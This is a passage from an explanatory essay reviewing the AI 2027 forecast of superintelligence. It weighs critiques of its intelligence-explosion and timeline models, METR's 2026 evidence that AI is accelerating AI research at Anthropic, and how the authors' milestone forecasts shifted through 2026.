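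Chan and colleagues project the historical estimates forward, assuming nothing else slows progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures, which gives an r of about 1.4, and start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Two months later, the formula gives infinite progress, which is impossible. The formula must therefore fail at some point, and nobody knows how much progress would accelerate before it does.

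Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly reply that Davidson's method misses improvements in what AI can do. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 one. They would also measure how much more a 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 one, which could be enormous. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they think this is too little.

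They are right that some abilities can't be gained from more of the same, but they have no measurement showing that the correction should be larger. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the correction could go the other way, since intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency. A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates the two effects, with one parameter for how much research AIs can do per chip and another for how quickly the tasks that only humans can do disappear. It leaves out the limits on experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute over chips.

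The speed of the rise also depends on how much software can improve. GATE, Epoch AI's model of economic automation, limits software to 10,000 times today's efficiency by default. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this far too low and note that Davidson's model allows a trillion times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software can still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research. GATE also makes software research depend on investment, so better software doesn't directly produce more research, and a rapid takeoff is less likely. But Kokotajlo and Lifland say GATE's makers don't claim that it predicts well near or after full automation, which makes it weak evidence about the path from SAR to ASI.

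### Guesses in the form of a model

The best-known criticism of AI 2027's numbers concerns an earlier stage, the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC). A year's delay in the SC delays every later stage, including ASI, by a year. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after reading both the forecast's text and its code.

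Part of the forecast extrapolated AI time horizons, which METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. The authors started with 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

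Titotal fitted another curve to METR's data about equally well, and it put the time horizon in 2030 at only a few months. The forecasters' write-up also included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but their simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment. A graph that the team had shared as AI 2027's prediction didn't come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They apologized for the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They defended their use of judgment by saying that no data exist for several factors they thought too important to leave out. They also defended the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Titotal replied that the curve would eventually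 take AI from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too little time to gain much new data or computing power. Lifland's revised model still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and more than 10% without the accelerating curve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* called the criticism welcome but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

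The larger mistakes were in how the model calculated how much AI would speed up research before the SC arrived. Titotal had objected to this part too, and Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that they hadn't had time to examine the objection closely and that the speed-up seemed reasonable. In December 2025 the team acknowledged that this part had ignored diminishing returns to software research. If AI permanently doubled the pace of research, the model had software efficiency growing twice as fast forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. The team also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help. Correcting this part of the model made Lifland's SC date about two years later, and including the computing power needed for experiments added about another year.

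These corrections don't apply directly to the later steps, because Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for diminishing returns between SAR and ASI. But those steps depend on guesses at least as much as the SC forecast does, and no AI has yet advanced far enough to test them. The authors added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast in December 2025, saying it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

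### From AI research to everything else

An AI could become brilliant at AI research while remaining mediocre at other work, such as diplomacy. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be unusually easy for AI to master because an agent can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the result is better. In biology and many other fields, feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive. They think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

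Erdil and Barnett make a related argument about research jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The rest also needed laboratory skills, equipment or coordination with other people, for example. They concluded that AI would automate much ordinary work before it could fully take over research. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes broad abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early because it is mostly cognitive, the data are easy to get and the incentives are strong. Kokotajlo and Lifland look right so far about the order of events, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. But AI's success at AI research is weaker evidence about medicine the more the two kinds of work differ.

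The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known alternative to AI 2027's view of the future. Steve Newman compared the two in 2026 on the blog Second Thoughts. He wrote that the "normal technology" view would be right if success at coding and on benchmarks didn't carry over easily to the wider world, adoption were slow, and AI never became radically superhuman because even a genius often needs trial and error. Slow adoption is compatible with ASI, because AI 2027 defines ASI by capability rather than use. The claim about trial and error, if true, would rule out ASI in many fields.

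Newman is less skeptical than this and expects enormous change within decades, but he questions whether automating coding would soon lead to automating the rest of AI research. Lifland replied that nobody thinks coding is enough on its own. Some people expect AI coders to help build the missing skills, and others expect coding ability to largely transfer to the other work. Newman also thought that AI companies' revenue, though extraordinary for such a young technology, was low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores implied. Kokotajlo countered that revenue had already overtaken AI 2027's prediction. These points can both be true, because AI 2027 predicted much less revenue for 2026 than one would expect if AI could do most office work.

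An AI would have to learn any skills that don't transfer from AI research, and Kokotajlo has suggested that it could do so from the experience of every copy in use. This would help a lot in fields where results come quickly, but the authors' median forecast leaves only about 12 to 20 days. If a million copies each argued a different lawsuit, hardly any would have a verdict after 20 days. They would have to learn from old cases, simulations and what earlier AIs had picked up on the job. That may be enough for law, where written records are plentiful, but it is less likely to be enough for skills that people mostly learn by doing and rarely write down.

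In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become about 95% reliable at many things that it now manages only 1 to 5% of the time, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. Such an AI would be very useful, but it wouldn't be an ASI.

Newman originally wrote that the explosive and more gradual views make the same predictions until AI reaches a very advanced level. When Lifland objected that careful observers should find evidence before then, Newman changed the sentence to say that the predictions don't differ "much".

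## The disputed points and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI 2027 makes enough dated predictions for its authors to measure how far reality lags behind the story. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% estimate to about 75% as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the choice of measures and the averaging method.

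AI 2027 places ASI 32 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, ASI would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and arrive in the autumn of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation at 65%, then moved the end date to mid-2030 because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

The average includes many things that have little to do with how soon an ASI would arrive. Steve Newman pointed out on Second Thoughts that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's help with AI research was only 17% of the level they had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo blame this mainly on having overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025. They now think AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally believed it did at the start of the story. That was a serious miss because the forecast relies on AIs doing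 the research that leads to ASI.

METR published better evidence on this point on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given METR's researchers access for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

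Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

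When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also cautions that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

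Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore check the trend in the scores but not the 80%. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Even on this more skeptical reading, progress has sped up a lot.

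Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

They estimate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. It surprised them, because in August even Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. With METR's low and high values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. The lower result is no higher than a figure Lifland and colleagues used for May 2026, so if METR's low value is right, the speed-up may not have been surprising.

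AI can be behind the scenario in the grading but ahead of it on the 1.7 figure because the grading mostly measures how far AI has come, while the 1.7 measures how fast it is progressing now. The 1.7 also covers all AI progress, whereas AI 2027's multipliers cover only software. If half of progress comes from computing power, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, and AI hasn't sped up that half, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast.

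The economist-style objection is that AI may be getting credit for progress that came from extra chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that it didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times as much overall progress, even if AI helped no more than before. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did add chips, since more productive researchers can make better use of them. AI would then still deserve some of the credit, but the gain from adding chips would disappear if the supply stopped growing.

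Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary widely. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12-fold by October 2026. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are bad at judging such effects. Thomas Kwa (2026) instead looked at output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI can write long programs so easily, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

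Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result, but now finds it implausible because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, enough to raise the overall pace by 10 to 12%. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so the estimate excludes whatever help it gave, whereas METR's comparison starts from a period with weaker models.

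A randomized trial could settle much of this. A company would have some teams work with year-old models for a few months, with the same computing power as the other teams, and compare the results. Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute would also help and should be much easier to get, if Anthropic agreed to publish them.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner

AI could double the pace of research once without setting off an explosion, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. Such an explosion is less likely in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model than in the April forecast. If research taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations.

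Taste matters most because, once AIs do all the coding on a fixed supply of chips, choosing better experiments is the main way left to speed up. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles research taste *a* times, and doubles the amount of research needed for the next step *b* times. Then:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(b − a)

A ratio of 1.2 means that *a* is 0.26 less than *b*. If *b* is 1, *a* is 0.74. At this rate, the tenth doubling takes about five times as long as the first. If *a* were 1.12 instead, each doubling would take 8% less time than the one before, and the tenth would take half as long as the first.

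Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, disagree enough to change the result. In August, Lifland raised a parameter for how quickly AIs gain taste from 2.1 to 2.3, while Halstead chose 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. They also now think the best researchers have a slightly larger edge in taste than the December model assumed. If the 20% came from Lifland's older settings and *b* is 1, his new settings reduce it to about 11%, while Kokotajlo's make *a* about 1.12, so doublings speed up. The true value of *b* is also uncertain, but someone could end up on either side without an extreme view of taste.

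According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. This led Lifland to expect faster progress. But a single result measures only how good AI's taste is now, and the forecast depends more on how fast it improves. Running the same tests on several generations of models would be more informative, especially if the tests included research questions that take months to resolve.

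Another change to the model in August lowered the probability it gives to a very fast takeoff. The model now simulates the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements. This partly addresses the objection that training takes months.

METR's findings bear on this dispute, but less than on the first. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years of progress on the index apparently produced a great deal of extra labor. The third looks a bit stronger, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

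Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second link, where a shortage of chips would matter. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. It doesn't test the view that chips limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR found no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favors accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

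The index can be used to watch for an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's model, the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, so a steady rise means that each doubling takes the same time. On METR's trend, Anthropic's score now rises by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If it still rises at that rate after AIs have taken over much more of the research, the feedback loop is weaker than the AI Futures Project thinks. If the rate reaches 60 points a year while computing power grows as usual, the project is probably right. Either result would be clearer if Anthropic reported its chips along with its scores.

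### Whether the gains spread to all cognitive work

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could arrive soon and still be far from a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), let alone an ASI. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't sway anyone who doubts that the gains would carry over to other work.

Direct evidence on this point is limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the idea that AI can learn only what a computer can grade. But they chose their tasks for relevance to AI research, so the results provide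 little evidence about how a model would do as a diplomat or a surgeon's adviser.

Revenue covers more kinds of work, but much of it comes from programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Revenue from customers outside software would be a better test, though people also pay for assistants that are far from expert.

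The authors' November odds imply that they expect the gains to spread quickly. They think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. A TED-AI could do AI research as well as the best humans, so it would roughly meet the standard for an SAR. Even the most cautious of them must therefore give at least a 35% chance that an SAR arriving in 2027 would lead to a TED-AI that same year. Lifland said in August that a shortage of data could lengthen the forecasts a bit, especially where synthetic data is a poor substitute.

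Researchers could test whether the step from SAR to TED-AI is likely to be short without waiting for an SAR. They could compare successive models on work where feedback is slow and companies have done little training, such as negotiating contracts or planning clinical trials, and have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. If models improved at this work about as fast as they do at coding, the case for a short step would be much stronger. If the gap with coding kept widening, AI could transform AI research years before it outdid experts in other fields.

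### How the forecasts moved

The authors have changed their main milestone as well as their dates. Since December 2025 they have mostly forecast the automated coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers it slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder (SC). The years and months in this table are medians:

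| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI, then called AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 (range for all authors) | 35 to 65% before 2028 (range for all authors) |

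In December 2025, both forecasters put the easier milestone later than they had put the harder ones that April. The forecasts have since moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited a faster trend in time horizons as a reason. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August they added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an AC would make them 20 times as fast. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date would be late 2027. The authors were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but admitted that they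 might have chosen the inputs with their existing views in mind. They were also still far from certain, and Lifland's 80% interval for the AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November forecast was a much bigger jump. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues used several methods for the new forecast. One extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line and gave an SAR in July or September 2027. Another extended the speed-up that researchers report and gave mid-2028. Neither method assumes that progress will accelerate further, so these dates don't depend on an intelligence explosion.

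Their full model gave the earliest date, February 2027, after they kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is their least convincing result, because they had to discard more than 96% of the simulations even with Kokotajlo's settings and hadn't worked out why the model had been wrong. If the model missed something important, the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later.

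Some readers thought METR's findings justified similar alarm. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She also judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that could plausibly be due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

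Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Tadepalli considered it unlikely and pointed to Google DeepMind, which had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI in public models even though its internal models were supposedly weaker. If AI help now decided who was ahead, DeepMind shouldn't have caught up so easily. This is modest evidence, because companies don't release all their best models and DeepMind's researchers use AI too.

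Tadepalli calls the November forecast a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but the update's headline forecasts stop at TED-AI, which falls short of ASI in AI 2027's terms. In February 2026 the authors did estimate the time from full coding automation to superintelligence, with medians of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. Adding these to their August medians for the AC would put ASI in late 2028 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. These dates are rough, since medians don't add up exactly and the authors revised their takeoff forecasts in August. Lifland, for one, expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

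The forecasts since August also assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and only some authors had allowed for deliberate slowdowns. An ASI could therefore arrive later than these dates if governments or companies choose to wait, even if the forecasts are otherwise right.
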